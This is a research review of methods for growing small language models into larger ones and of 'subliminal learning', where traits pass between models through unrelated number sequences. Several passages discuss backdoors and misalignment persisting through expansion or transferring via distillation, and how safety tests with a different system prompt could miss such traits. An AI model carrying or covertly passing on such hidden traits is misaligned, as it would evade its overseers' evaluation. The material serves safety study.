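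Two later methods make the copies differ while still preserving the function exactly. LEMON divides the output weight unequally, for example splitting 3 into 2 and 1. The gradient for a unit's input weight is proportional to its output weight, so one copy initially changes twice as fast as the other. HyperCloning can add noise to one copy's output weight and subtract the same noise from the other's, giving, for example, 1.6 and 1.4. Samragh and colleagues found that the noise helped very little, because the copies diverged in most layers even without it. They suspect that dropout caused this divergence.

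### Exact and approximate growth in language models

Preserving the smaller network's function exactly does not always lead to the fastest training. In the BERT experiments, plain copying saved 30% of the computation needed to train the large model. A version that copied the added units from the next layer up began with a higher loss but saved 38%. Adding an initial stage that trained only parts of the network increased the saving to 45%.

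*Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training* (Wang, Panda and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fixed copying rule with a learned one. Its method, LiGO, turns each weight matrix W of the smaller network into BWAᵀ, where A and B are learned, and combines the resulting layers to make additional ones. LiGO trains this map for about 100 steps before ordinary training begins. Unit copying and layer stacking are special cases of LiGO, but the learned map does not guarantee that the larger network's output matches the smaller one's.

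Layer stacking repeats a small model's whole stack of layers, so that six layers repeated four times make 24. Because activations pass through the same layers repeatedly, the larger model's outputs differ from the small model's. *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) compared several ways of growing a 400-million-parameter model to 1.1 billion parameters, and stacking still did best, with a speedup of 49% over training from scratch. Copying units to widen the model gave no speedup, and mixing 20% random noise into the copies improved the result. Stacking an untrained network did not help, but stacking a small model trained on just 1 billion tokens did. The larger model therefore benefits from what the small one learned, even when it does not reproduce the small model's outputs.

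HyperCloning, which makes a network wider but not deeper, produced much better results than the widening methods in that comparison. Samragh and colleagues argue that those methods did not preserve the small network's function, although *Stacking Your Transformers* describes its copying method as strictly function-preserving. The amount of training the small models had already received may matter more. OLMo-1B, one of the small models used for HyperCloning, had trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, compared with 10 billion for those in the stacking experiments.

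| Experiment | Same output at the start? | Saving over training from scratch | Final quality compared with training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| bert2BERT, BERT | No | 45% of computation | Benchmark average of 85.7, against 85.5 |
| bert2BERT, GPT | No | 47% of computation | Better on two texts, worse on one |
| LiGO, BERT-Base | No | 45% of computation | Similar |
| LiGO, GPT2-Medium | No | 22.5% of computation | Similar |
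| LEMON, BERT | Yes | 25.5% or 33.2% of computation | Higher on all eight scores |
| Layer stacking, 7 billion parameters | No | 194 instead of 300 billion tokens | Same loss |
| HyperCloning, 1.3 to 2.9 billion parameters | Yes | 2.2 to 4 times as fast | Higher average on ten tasks |

These savings are not directly comparable because the stacking figures include the training of the small model, while HyperCloning's leave it out because anyone can download a small model that is already trained.

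### Turning dense models into mixtures of experts

An ordinary, or dense, transformer uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some feed-forward networks with several alternatives, called experts, and a small router that chooses among them for each token. *Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2022) builds such a model from a dense one by copying the original feed-forward network into every expert and giving the router random weights.

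Since the experts start out identical, the output depends on how strongly the router weights them, not on which ones it picks. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the original output, while 0.3 and 0.2 give half of it. Some routers also leave certain tokens without any expert. The upcycled model therefore starts out worse than the dense one. Komatsuzaki and colleagues tried rescaling the weights to sum to 1, but this made their language models worse. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a way to preserve the original output exactly when using smaller experts. The method splits the feed-forward network into two halves, duplicates them and sets up the router to always pick one copy of each half.

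Upcycled versions of Google's T5-Base and T5-Large beat the dense originals by 1.5 to 2 points on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after about 50% more training. A mixture-of-experts model trained from scratch needed about 120% of the dense model's training budget to catch up with the upcycled one. With more computation than that, starting from scratch may be better. *OLMoE* (2024) tested upcycling on a dense model that had seen 2 trillion tokens and decided against it, partly because it ties the new model to the old one's design. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) found that the advantage of upcycling shrinks as the dense model gets larger and is trained for longer.

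Inheriting fewer of the trained weights can help here too. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) randomly re-initializes some of the copied weights, because models made by plain upcycling learn more slowly in the long run. The resulting model, which uses 5.9 billion parameters per token, performed about as well as a dense 13-billion-parameter model from the same family and took roughly a quarter of the computation to train.

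### How far growth can go

Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, widened GPT-2-style models to as many as 1.2 billion parameters. Their method multiplies the smaller model's weights by 0.4, fills the new positions with zeros and adds noise everywhere, so the larger model's output differs from the smaller one's. It still beat both Net2Net and training from scratch. Doubling the parameter count was most reliable, and growing from a smaller model no longer helped beyond some larger factor.

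The advantage was clearest up to about 20 training tokens per parameter, but developers now often train for far longer. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Stacking may hold up better than widening in such long runs. In *Stacking Your Transformers*, a 410-million-parameter model still had a 31% speedup after 700 billion tokens (about 1,700 per parameter), down from 53% at 400 billion.

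*Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (Unlu, 2026) compared starting points built from the same model of 8.5 million parameters. Exact copying did best in 16-step runs, and in 128-step runs with dropout and shuffled data. In 128-step runs without that randomness, the best starting point kept the small network in one half of the model and left the other half inactive at first. Both starting points preserve the small model's function, so one could not have predicted which would do better from preservation alone. The result fits the explanation that exact copies need some randomness to separate, but the runs were very short. *SPARKLING* (2026) found that preserving the scale of the activations and breaking the symmetry between copies each improved the final model.

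Growth has been used to produce large models, though Mallik and colleagues describe it as largely absent from production training. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports using a single machine with eight GPUs to grow a small dense model, in four stages, into a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters.

### Which traits survive

Immediately after an exact expansion, the two models assign the same probability to every text. Everything the small model does therefore carries over, including its skills, biases, refusal habits and any backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger). Even a LoRA adapter for the small model would keep its effect if the developer expanded it by the same copying rule. Approximate expansion does not guarantee this. Even if the average loss rises only from 1.67 to 1.70, a rare behaviour could change a great deal, because it has little effect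 on the average.

No published work seems to have directly tested how well the smaller network's traits survive further training. The growth experiments measure loss and benchmark scores, not whether a particular preference, refusal habit or backdoor persists. They also mostly grow pretrained models and then continue pretraining, so they provide little evidence about traits added by fine-tuning.

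Indirect evidence suggests that some of what the larger model inherits fades. Samragh and colleagues saw catastrophic forgetting early in training, most clearly in the model grown from OLMo-1B, although its scores later recovered. LEMON's expanded image models also lost accuracy at first, and lost more at higher learning rates. When Samragh and colleagues grew the same OPT model from checkpoints trained on 16, 32 and 64 billion tokens, the differences between the resulting models shrank as training continued. Mallik and colleagues found that the more they enlarged a model, the more its internal measurements resembled those of a model trained from scratch.

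Growth can also have a lasting effect on the larger model. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that a conventionally trained model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while models that had gained layers during training kept improving up to the last layer. This difference comes from the growth procedure rather than from a trait of the small model.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey of how unsafe traits reach successor models, cites earlier work in which backdoors persisted through later safety training. Those models stayed the same size, but the result gives some reason for concern about expanded models too. The survey recommends assessing safety separately from capability after each update. To test growth directly, researchers could plant a trait in one of two copies of a small model, expand both and train them on the same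 text. The copy without the planted trait is needed because the new text could itself teach the trait.

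## Subliminal learning between copies of one base model

A model grown from a smaller one inherits its traits because it inherits its weights. Two copies of one base model also start with the same weights, and a trait can pass from one to the other through text that seems unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in a July 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in April 2026. The effect is strongest when the model that learns from the text is a copy of the model that wrote it, whereas ordinary text about a trait should influence any model that can read it.

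### The number-sequence experiment

Cloud and colleagues gave one copy of a model, the teacher, a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling it that it loved owls, then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment and quotes a typical request, which lists 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asks for up to ten more values of at most three digits. The owl-loving teacher in this repetition continued with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436. A filter discards any answer containing anything other than numbers in the requested format.

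A second copy of the model, the student, trains on about 10,000 of these requests and answers without seeing the teacher's system prompt. The researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 wordings. The trait has transferred if the student names the teacher's animal more often than it did before training, and more often than a control student trained on numbers from an unprompted copy.

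Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was misalignment instead of a preference for an animal. Shuffling the numbers across answers largely eliminated the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues also tried and failed to identify the trait from the data alone, both by asking other language models to judge the sequences and by placing the sequences in a model's prompt.

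Transfer was consistent in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen2.5-7B only preferences for some animals transferred. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models, so nearly all later research on the mechanism uses openly available models, in which the effect is less reliable.

### Why a shared start helps

Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student have in common, and let D be the small change in weights that gives the teacher its trait. Let f(θ) be the model's outputs on the training inputs, and J the Jacobian at θ₀, a matrix that records how much each output changes with each weight. If D is small, the teacher's outputs move by about

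f(θ₀ + D) − f(θ₀) ≈ JD

The student starts at θ₀ and trains to match the teacher, with the loss ½‖f(θ) − f(θ₀ + D)‖². The gradient of this loss at θ₀ is −JᵀJD, so with learning rate η the student's first step is

s = ηJᵀJD

The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

s · D = η DᵀJᵀJD = η‖JD‖² ≥ 0

A squared length is never negative, so the student's first step cannot point away from the teacher's change, whatever the training inputs are. If the student starts from different weights, the Jacobian is different and the product can have either sign. A student trained on sampled tokens gets only a noisy version of the teacher's outputs, but the inequality still holds on average, with an extra weighting from the softmax function.

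The inequality does not guarantee that the student acquires the teacher's trait. Suppose a model has two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2) and D = (3, −1), so the teacher's output moves by 3 − 2 = 1. With η = 0.1, the student's step is (0.1, 0.2), and its inner product with D is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The product is positive, but the student has raised its second weight while the teacher lowered it. If the trait depends only on the second weight, the student has moved away from the trait. If D were (2, −1) instead, the teacher's output would not move and the student would learn nothing.

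The guarantee covers the trait itself in one special case, when D is a single small gradient step on the loss that defines the trait. D then points in the direction of steepest descent, so a student step whose inner product with D is non-negative cannot raise that loss, to a first approximation. Real training falls outside this case because teachers and students take many steps, and the student's Jacobian changes as it trains.

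Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, work through a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. A teacher learns to classify digits, and nobody trains its auxiliary outputs. A student with the same initialization then learns to match only those auxiliary outputs, on images of random noise, and becomes able to classify digits it has never seen. For one teacher step and one student step, Li and colleagues show that the change in the student's digit scores is

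Δz ≈ −η η_T MMᵀ∇ℓ

where η_T is the teacher's learning rate, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the teacher's classification loss with respect to those scores, and M describes how the digit outputs and auxiliary outputs depend on the layers they share. A matrix of the form MMᵀ cannot reverse the direction of improvement. With few auxiliary outputs it has low rank, so it blocks part of the signal. Over many steps, changing weights and the influence of other images break this symmetry, although a helpful component remains.

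Starting from the same weights is not enough to ensure that a trait transfers between language models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) made teacher and student from the same checkpoint of Pythia-160M, and repeated the number experiment with checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. At early checkpoints, the teachers learned their preference almost perfectly, but their students acquired little of it. Transfer rose sharply only later in pretraining. Teacher and student started from identical weights at every stage, so the amount of transfer must also depend on how pretraining has changed the model.

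### Learning the teacher's steering vector

The gradient argument doesn't fully explain the founding experiment, because a teacher with a system prompt has exactly the student's weights. D is therefore zero, and only the teacher's activations differ. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues offer a possible explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (June 2026). They argue that the prompt acts much like a steering vector and that the student learns this vector from the numbers.

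Adding a constant vector v to a layer's activations is equivalent to changing a bias term. If the student could train that bias directly, the inequality above would apply with v in place of D. LoRA adapters change matrices rather than biases, but Blank and colleagues found that training on numbers generated by a cat-loving teacher still pushed the student's activations slightly but consistently along the teacher's direction.

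They define the two vectors as averages over number prompts x:

v_teacher = mean[ h(x with the trait prompt) − h(x with a neutral prompt) ]

v_student = mean[ h(x) after training − h(x) before training ]

where h is the activation at the marker that opens the model's turn. During the first 1,000 training steps, the student's shift became steadily more similar to v_teacher. For students trained on ordinary numbers, the cosine similarity stayed near 0.1. To test whether the vectors cause the transfer, the researchers intervened at both ends of the process:

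| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove v_teacher from the prompted teacher while it writes numbers | Students acquire almost none of the preference |
| Steer the teacher with v_teacher and give it no trait prompt | Students acquire the preference |
| Undo the trained student's shift along v_student | More than half of the preference disappears |
| Steer an untrained model with v_student | The preference appears without training |

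The evidence is stronger for the teacher than for the student. In Qwen, steering with v_student did not fully reproduce the preference, and removing the vector did not eliminate it, so Blank and colleagues do not claim that the vector explains everything.

Their account also explains how numbers unrelated to cats can transmit a preference for cats. A vector that makes a model favour cats also changes which numbers it chooses. The filter removes any mention of cats but leaves the altered numbers, and a student can reproduce those numbers by learning the vector. Students even learned random vectors, which produced no recognizable trait.

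If the effect on numbers is arbitrary, it should differ between models. Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. They steered each model with its own vector for a trait and measured whether this helped it predict text from a teacher with that trait. Steering reduced the loss most reliably on the model's own text. Steering OLMo with its own vectors increased its loss on Qwen's numbers.

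Hadley and Gultepe tested the role of arbitrary structure more directly by adding random noise to a model's weights before making both teacher and student from it. With the noise, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B. If transfer relied on learned associations, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened it.

Other results on the steering account conflict with one another. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) biased teachers with a trained steering vector instead of a prompt. The students' activations shifted along the same vector, most strongly near the layers where the teacher was steered. Subtracting the vector from the teacher generally reversed the shift. Hadley and Gultepe found similar copying when the teacher was steered but not when it was prompted, even though students of prompted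 teachers acquired the preference at least as well.

The choice of vector may explain part of this disagreement. Hadley and Gultepe compared their prompted students with a vector built from requests to talk about an animal, whereas Blank and colleagues used the shift caused by the teacher's system prompt. This difference does not explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a working steering vector on a prompted teacher's numbers.

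*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports an intermediate result for a model that processes both images and text. Across 30 students, the constant part of the activation shift had a cosine similarity of 0.63 with the shift caused by the teacher's prompt, but it covered only 26% of the distance. Much of that similarity was not specific to the trait. After the researchers centred the vectors to remove what they had in common, the similarity was 0.31 to the student's own teacher and −0.15 to teachers with other traits of the same kind.

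Later results cast doubt on the steering account's prediction that a preference will transfer poorly if its vector steers the model poorly. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals in Qwen and found that preferences for those whose vectors steered the model poorly, including frogs and rabbits, failed to transfer. Feng and colleagues later obtained strong transfer of the frog and rabbit preferences in the same model with different training settings. In Pythia, Tang and colleagues found that steerability no longer predicted transfer once they accounted for the strength of the teacher's own preference.

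### Entangled tokens and divergence tokens

Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur et al., 2025) proposed an earlier explanation based on the output matrix. A language model's vocabulary has far more entries than its final vector has numbers, so the model cannot adjust every logit independently. Raising the logit of "owl" also raises the logits of some unrelated tokens, such as "087". Zur and colleagues call such pairs entangled tokens. An owl-loving teacher would then write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to write "087" would become more likely to say "owl".

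They tested the idea without training, by telling Qwen2.5-7B in its system prompt that it loved a particular number. This increased the model's preference for the paired animal in 12 of 18 cases, whereas the original training experiment had worked for seven animals. The two methods also succeeded and failed on several of the same animals, which suggests a common cause.

Entanglement cannot be the whole explanation, because Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer after removing the entangled tokens from the training data. Blank and colleagues also note that a student that names cats as its favourite animal never names them as its least favourite, as it should if training simply made the word "cat" more likely everywhere.

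Number frequencies may still matter more in some models than in others. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in an unbiased model's sequences with a random draw that matched only the biased teacher's number frequencies. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia-160M but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models with 1 billion parameters. In larger chat models, the signal seems to depend on which number follows which text, because shuffling a teacher's numbers removed most of the effect without changing their frequencies.

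Schrodi and colleagues looked for the signal at particular token positions. At most positions, an owl-loving and a cat-loving teacher would choose the same next token. At a few, several continuations are about equally likely, and the teacher's bias determines which one it chooses. For example, after "654, " the owl-loving teacher might slightly favour "823" and the cat-loving one "571". Schrodi and colleagues called these divergence tokens. Only these tokens distinguish the two teachers' data, and when they left them out of the training loss, the effect disappeared.

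Divergence tokens are compatible with the steering account, because they are where the data contain the signal, and the steering vector is what the student learns from it. Neither explains why training on the same kind of data sometimes fails. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a method for recovering an approximation of the teacher's prompt from its numbers. It worked even on data from two Llama 3 models whose students barely changed. Those data therefore contained the signal, and the students probably failed to learn it because of how they were trained.

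### LoRA rank, full fine-tuning and the optimizer

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the rank of the student's adapter. Transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks and strongest in between, at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights, and concluded that the effect is a fragile product of low-rank training. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama or OLMo.

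In November 2026, Feng and colleagues explained the inverted U. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all ranks, but low ranks needed a much higher rate than high ranks. Feng and colleagues reproduced the inverted U with a shared rate. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named cats in 87% of its answers and a fully fine-tuned student in 3%.

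Subliminal learning also occurred with full fine-tuning, but it needed much more data. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B, and most come from a single training run. The penalty discourages large weights in the adapter.

| Teacher's animal | Number sequences | Student's training | Answers naming the animal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10,000 | LoRA, rank 8 | 62 |
| Cat | 10,000 | LoRA, rank 128 | 0 |
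| Cat | 10,000 | LoRA, rank 128, with penalty | 78 |
| Cat | 25,800 | LoRA, rank 1 | 87 |
| Cat | 25,800 | Full fine-tuning | 3 |
| Owl | 250,000 | LoRA, rank 2 | 98 |
| Owl | 250,000 | LoRA, rank 256 | 96 |
| Owl | 1,000,000 | Full fine-tuning | 86 |

High-rank students that trained on the same 10,000 sequences 40 times acquired less of the preference than students that saw 25,800 different sequences twice. Feng and colleagues suggest that a low rank, a penalty and more varied data all favour simple solutions, and that a preference for cats is a simple change to the model. A less constrained student can memorize the particular numbers instead.

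Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer, so these experiments show how much transfer is possible more than how much is typical. A developer would be more likely to choose the rate that gives the best predictions on held-out sequences. When the researchers did this, cat and dolphin preferences still transferred best at low ranks, but owl and dog preferences transferred little at any rank.

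Transfer also depends on the type of teacher. Morgulis and Hewitt obtained transfer under full fine-tuning with only 10,000 sequences from steered teachers, and Feng and colleagues confirmed this. With prompted teachers, transfer at that scale was close to zero.

A similar dispute concerns the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, while adaptive optimizers such as Adam scale the step for each weight separately. Blank and colleagues found that SGD did not transfer the preference even when it reached a similarly low loss. They traced the failure to a small group of adapter weights with very large gradients, which outweighed the weak signal along the teacher's vector. When they ran SGD with step sizes copied from Adam, the preference transferred.

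Nief and colleagues found transfer with plain SGD after tuning its learning rate, as did Morgulis and Hewitt, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this. Differences in data again seem to explain much of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues transferred the cat preference using SGD with a very high learning rate and 100,000 different sequences. When they instead repeated 10,000 sequences for the same number of steps, SGD failed but an adaptive optimizer succeeded.

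Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia-160M under full fine-tuning with plain SGD, so neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimizer is necessary, although both make transfer much easier with datasets of the usual size. The claim that only certain models are susceptible also needs caution. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe raised Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the target animals to almost 100% with three times as much data and a search for suitable settings.

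### The prompt around the numbers

The effect can also depend on text that has no connection with the trait. Qwen's default system prompt identifies the model as Qwen and calls it a helpful assistant. Nief and colleagues trained students on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers with this prompt, with a version that named ChatGPT, or with an empty prompt, and then tested each student with all three. With rank-32 adapters, the share of answers that mentioned wolves was:

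| System prompt during training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt | Tested with empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

The students trained with the Qwen or ChatGPT prompt showed a strong preference only when the test used the same prompt. The 19.9% for the student trained with the Qwen prompt is weak evidence of transfer, since the student trained with an empty prompt scored nearly as high under the ChatGPT prompt. A safety test with a different system prompt from the training data could therefore miss an acquired trait almost entirely.

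Nief and colleagues then switched the adapter on and off at individual token positions. For cats and eagles, keeping it on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt preserved most of the effect, and switching it off only there removed most of the effect. When the system prompt was empty, the markers between conversation turns had the same role. In these students, the preference seems to enter the activations at tokens that occur in both training and testing.

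This makes it less clear that a constant vector is added everywhere, but the two findings may be compatible, because Blank and colleagues measured their vectors at the marker that opens the model's turn, which is one of those recurring tokens.

However, transfer does not always require recurring prompt text. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Qwen when they left out the conversation markers, but Tang and colleagues found it in Pythia, a base model that uses neither markers nor a system prompt. Tang and colleagues' training examples began with phrases such as "Here is a number sequence:", and their tests began with phrases such as "My favorite animal is the".

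### From favourite animals to skills and misalignment

The same process can strengthen a skill. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, then answered ordinary instructions unrelated to counting. A student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% on the counting task, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. The student could already count letters to some extent, so the experiment does not show the transfer of a wholly new ability.

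Feng and colleagues repeated a second experiment from that work, in which the teacher had a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a question contained a female name. Students learned from the teacher's soft labels on number sequences. The backdoor transferred best at ranks 3 to 8, less well at ranks 1 and 2, and not at all under full fine-tuning. The teacher's backdoor needed about three directions in each adapted matrix, whereas one or two were enough for most of the animal preferences. The best rank may therefore depend on how complex the trait is, although one teacher is too few to establish this.

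Misalignment can also transfer through on-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores text the student wrote. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made teachers misaligned by training them on harmful answers to one kind of request. Students began as copies of the original, well-behaved model and trained only on harmless requests. Misalignment transferred more strongly through on-policy distillation than when the students imitated text the teacher had written. Filtering the teacher's text cannot prevent transfer in on-policy distillation, because the students don't train on it. Training with an aligned teacher restored good behaviour.

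Transfer through soft labels can be less hidden than transfer through numbers. Tang and colleagues removed all mentions of animals from the text in their on-policy experiments, but the teacher's probabilities still covered the whole vocabulary, including the name of its favourite animal. When they limited the loss to the teacher's ten most probable tokens and excluded 43 animal-name tokens, transfer from a bear-loving teacher fell sharply. Some transfer remained, possibly because the loss still included other tokens with related meanings.

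## Subliminal learning between different base models

In nearly all the experiments above, teacher and student were copies of one base model. Early attempts with different base models failed. According to *Beyond Owls*, Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. This agreed with the gradient argument, which guarantees a helpful first step only if the two models start from the same weights. In August 2026, Hadley and Gultepe still considered a shared start necessary. On their account, the link between liking owls and writing certain numbers is an accident of one model's weights, so a student whose weights lack that link cannot pick up the preference from the numbers.

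But GPT-4.1 and Qwen have different tokenizers, training data, initial weights and probably shapes, so a failed transfer between them doesn't show which differences matter. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues published a test that varied these factors separately.

### The Pythia and OLMo tests

The test used versions of Pythia-160M pretrained from different random seeds. Some have the same initial weights but saw the training text in a different order, and others differ in both respects. Tang and colleagues also wanted models with different initial weights and the same data order. EleutherAI had released models described this way, but Tang and colleagues found that their initial weights were the same, so they pretrained two models of their own. They made a similar comparison with 1-billion-parameter OLMo models, using three different collections of pretraining text instead of different orders.

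"Same initialization" has a narrower meaning here than in the previous section. The models share only the random weights they had before pretraining, and their pretrained weights differ.

Each teacher learned its preference from 50 sentence openings completed with the target animal. A student then trained on 10,000 of that teacher's filtered number sequences. Tang and colleagues measured the probability that the student assigned to the animal after 50 new openings, and compared it with the probability assigned by a control student trained with the same settings on numbers from a model without the preference.

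Because transfer depends heavily on training settings, they usually combined ten versions of the teacher with 30 to 56 settings for the student. They counted a run as transfer only if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control for that pair of models did. To find out how often this would happen by chance, they repeatedly shuffled which runs counted as controls. When both initial weights and data order differed, 5,010 of about 26,900 runs beat every control, whereas 95% of the shuffles produced 586 or fewer such runs.

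| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
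| OLMo, same initialization, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different initialization, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Different size (Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M) | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Transfer occurred under every condition, so none of these shared properties is necessary. Starting from the teacher's own pretrained weights still makes transfer far stronger. Averaged over all runs for the dog preference, successful or not, same-model pairs gained 45 points more than pairs that differed in both initialization and data order, and 38 points more than pairs that differed only in data order. A shared random start therefore accounts for a small part of the advantage in Pythia, and in OLMo it made no detectable difference.

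The medians should be read with care because they leave out unsuccessful runs and combine results for different animals. In the row for Pythia models that differ in both respects, the median was 5.6 points for dogs but below 1 for cats, lions and pigs. The last two rows cover only dogs, so the median of 2.5 for a different architecture should be compared with 5.6, not with 0.8. Pythia and OLMo have similar tokenizers, so this part of the test provides little evidence about tokenizer mismatches.

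The largest gains between different Pythia models often came after long training, up to 20 passes over the same 10,000 sequences. This training made the students somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, but transfer was detectable much earlier. The training hardly affected general language modelling in OLMo, so its gains of 2 to 3 points may be a better guide to ordinary distillation.

The comparison between same-model and different-model students also depends on training time. In same-model Pythia pairs, the preference for dogs peaked after 3 to 10 passes through the training data and then declined, while average transfer between different models was still rising at the end of training. When students trained on the same numbers from the same teacher, the same-model student stayed ahead throughout training in 70 of 72 Pythia comparisons and all 15 OLMo comparisons. In the other two Pythia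 comparisons, a student from a different base model eventually overtook it.

### Good teachers and good students

Swapping which model is the teacher and which is the student can change the result considerably. Both exceptions had the same teacher, which Tang and colleagues had pretrained with nominally the same settings as Pythia-160M. This model passed the dog preference strongly to the original Pythia-160M and to a second retrained version but acquired little from either. The original Pythia-160M acquired the preference readily from both retrained versions but passed on little. Among the OLMo models, the one pretrained on the C4 web collection was the better teacher and the one pretrained on Dolma was the better student.

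In the four Pythia models that Tang and colleagues tested with several animals, the strongest teachers and students varied by animal, so these roles are not fixed properties of a model. The imbalances were much smaller for cats, lions and pigs than for dogs.

Models also develop the abilities to teach and to learn at different times. Tang and colleagues took 13 checkpoints from one pretraining run and used each as a teacher for every other. The amount of transfer was close to the teacher checkpoint's score multiplied by the student checkpoint's score, with a correction for how near the two were in training. This formula accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation in Pythia. For example, a teacher scoring 6 and a student scoring 5 would give 30 points of transfer, while the same teacher and a student scoring 1 would give 6. At 85,000 steps, Pythia-160M was a better teacher than student, as later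 checkpoints acquired more from the numbers it generated than it did.

The difference was clearer with soft labels. In all 33 sets of checkpoints, a teacher with 2,000 steps of pretraining passed its preference to students from later checkpoints. Teachers from later checkpoints had stronger preferences but passed almost nothing to a student with 2,000 steps.

Even if a model barely influences a copy of itself, a developer therefore cannot conclude that the model is a harmless teacher, because the copy may be a poor student.

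### Soft labels and animal names

The soft-label experiments used on-policy distillation. To give the teachers a preference, Tang and colleagues trained them on about 8,000 synthetic documents that mentioned in passing how much people love a particular animal, such as bears. They then paired ten versions of Pythia-160M in all 100 teacher-student combinations. For both bears and lions, every student ended up assigning the animal a higher probability than its control did, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage.

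The bear preference also passed between Pythia models of different sizes, between Pythia and AMD's version of OLMo, and between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. It transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the student acquired more of the preference from the other model than from a teacher made from its own base. The difference was about 30 points when AMD's model taught Pythia-410M or Pythia-1B. Pythia-160M was again unusual, as it passed the preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them.

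Soft labels may transfer the trait between base models because the teacher's probabilities include animal names that never appear in the text (see the previous section). After the fine-tuning, words related to bears appeared among the teacher's ten most probable tokens more than a hundred times as often as before. A student with the same tokens can copy these probabilities directly, whatever its initialization, so the transfer does not necessarily mean that soft labels remove the barrier between base models.

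When the loss excluded animal-name tokens, some transfer remained between copies of one model, but almost none from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. So most of the transfer between the two Pythia models depended on animal-name tokens, and transfer that didn't depend on them seems to have needed a shared base. The second conclusion is based on only one pair of different models, tested in one direction, with a loss limited to the teacher's most probable tokens.

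### Qwen to Llama and Qwen to Nemotron

Results with number sequences are similar for larger chat models. Feng and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B to love cats and had it write a million sequences, then trained Llama-3.1-8B and another copy of Qwen on them. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. They ran each setting once, but two runs per student on 200,000 sequences showed the same gap. Schrodi and colleagues had earlier found some transfer between Gemma and Qwen.

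Part of the preference transferred from Qwen to Llama even though their tokenizers split numbers differently. The experiment used 100 times as much data as the original number experiment. A Llama student trained on numbers from an unprompted Qwen would be a stronger control than the untrained model.

Blank and colleagues attribute weaker transfer between models to steering vectors altering the numbers differently in each model. The effect may be less model-specific within one family. They compared two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one trained to follow instructions and one to reason at length, and found that steering each model with its own vector helped it predict the other's numbers.

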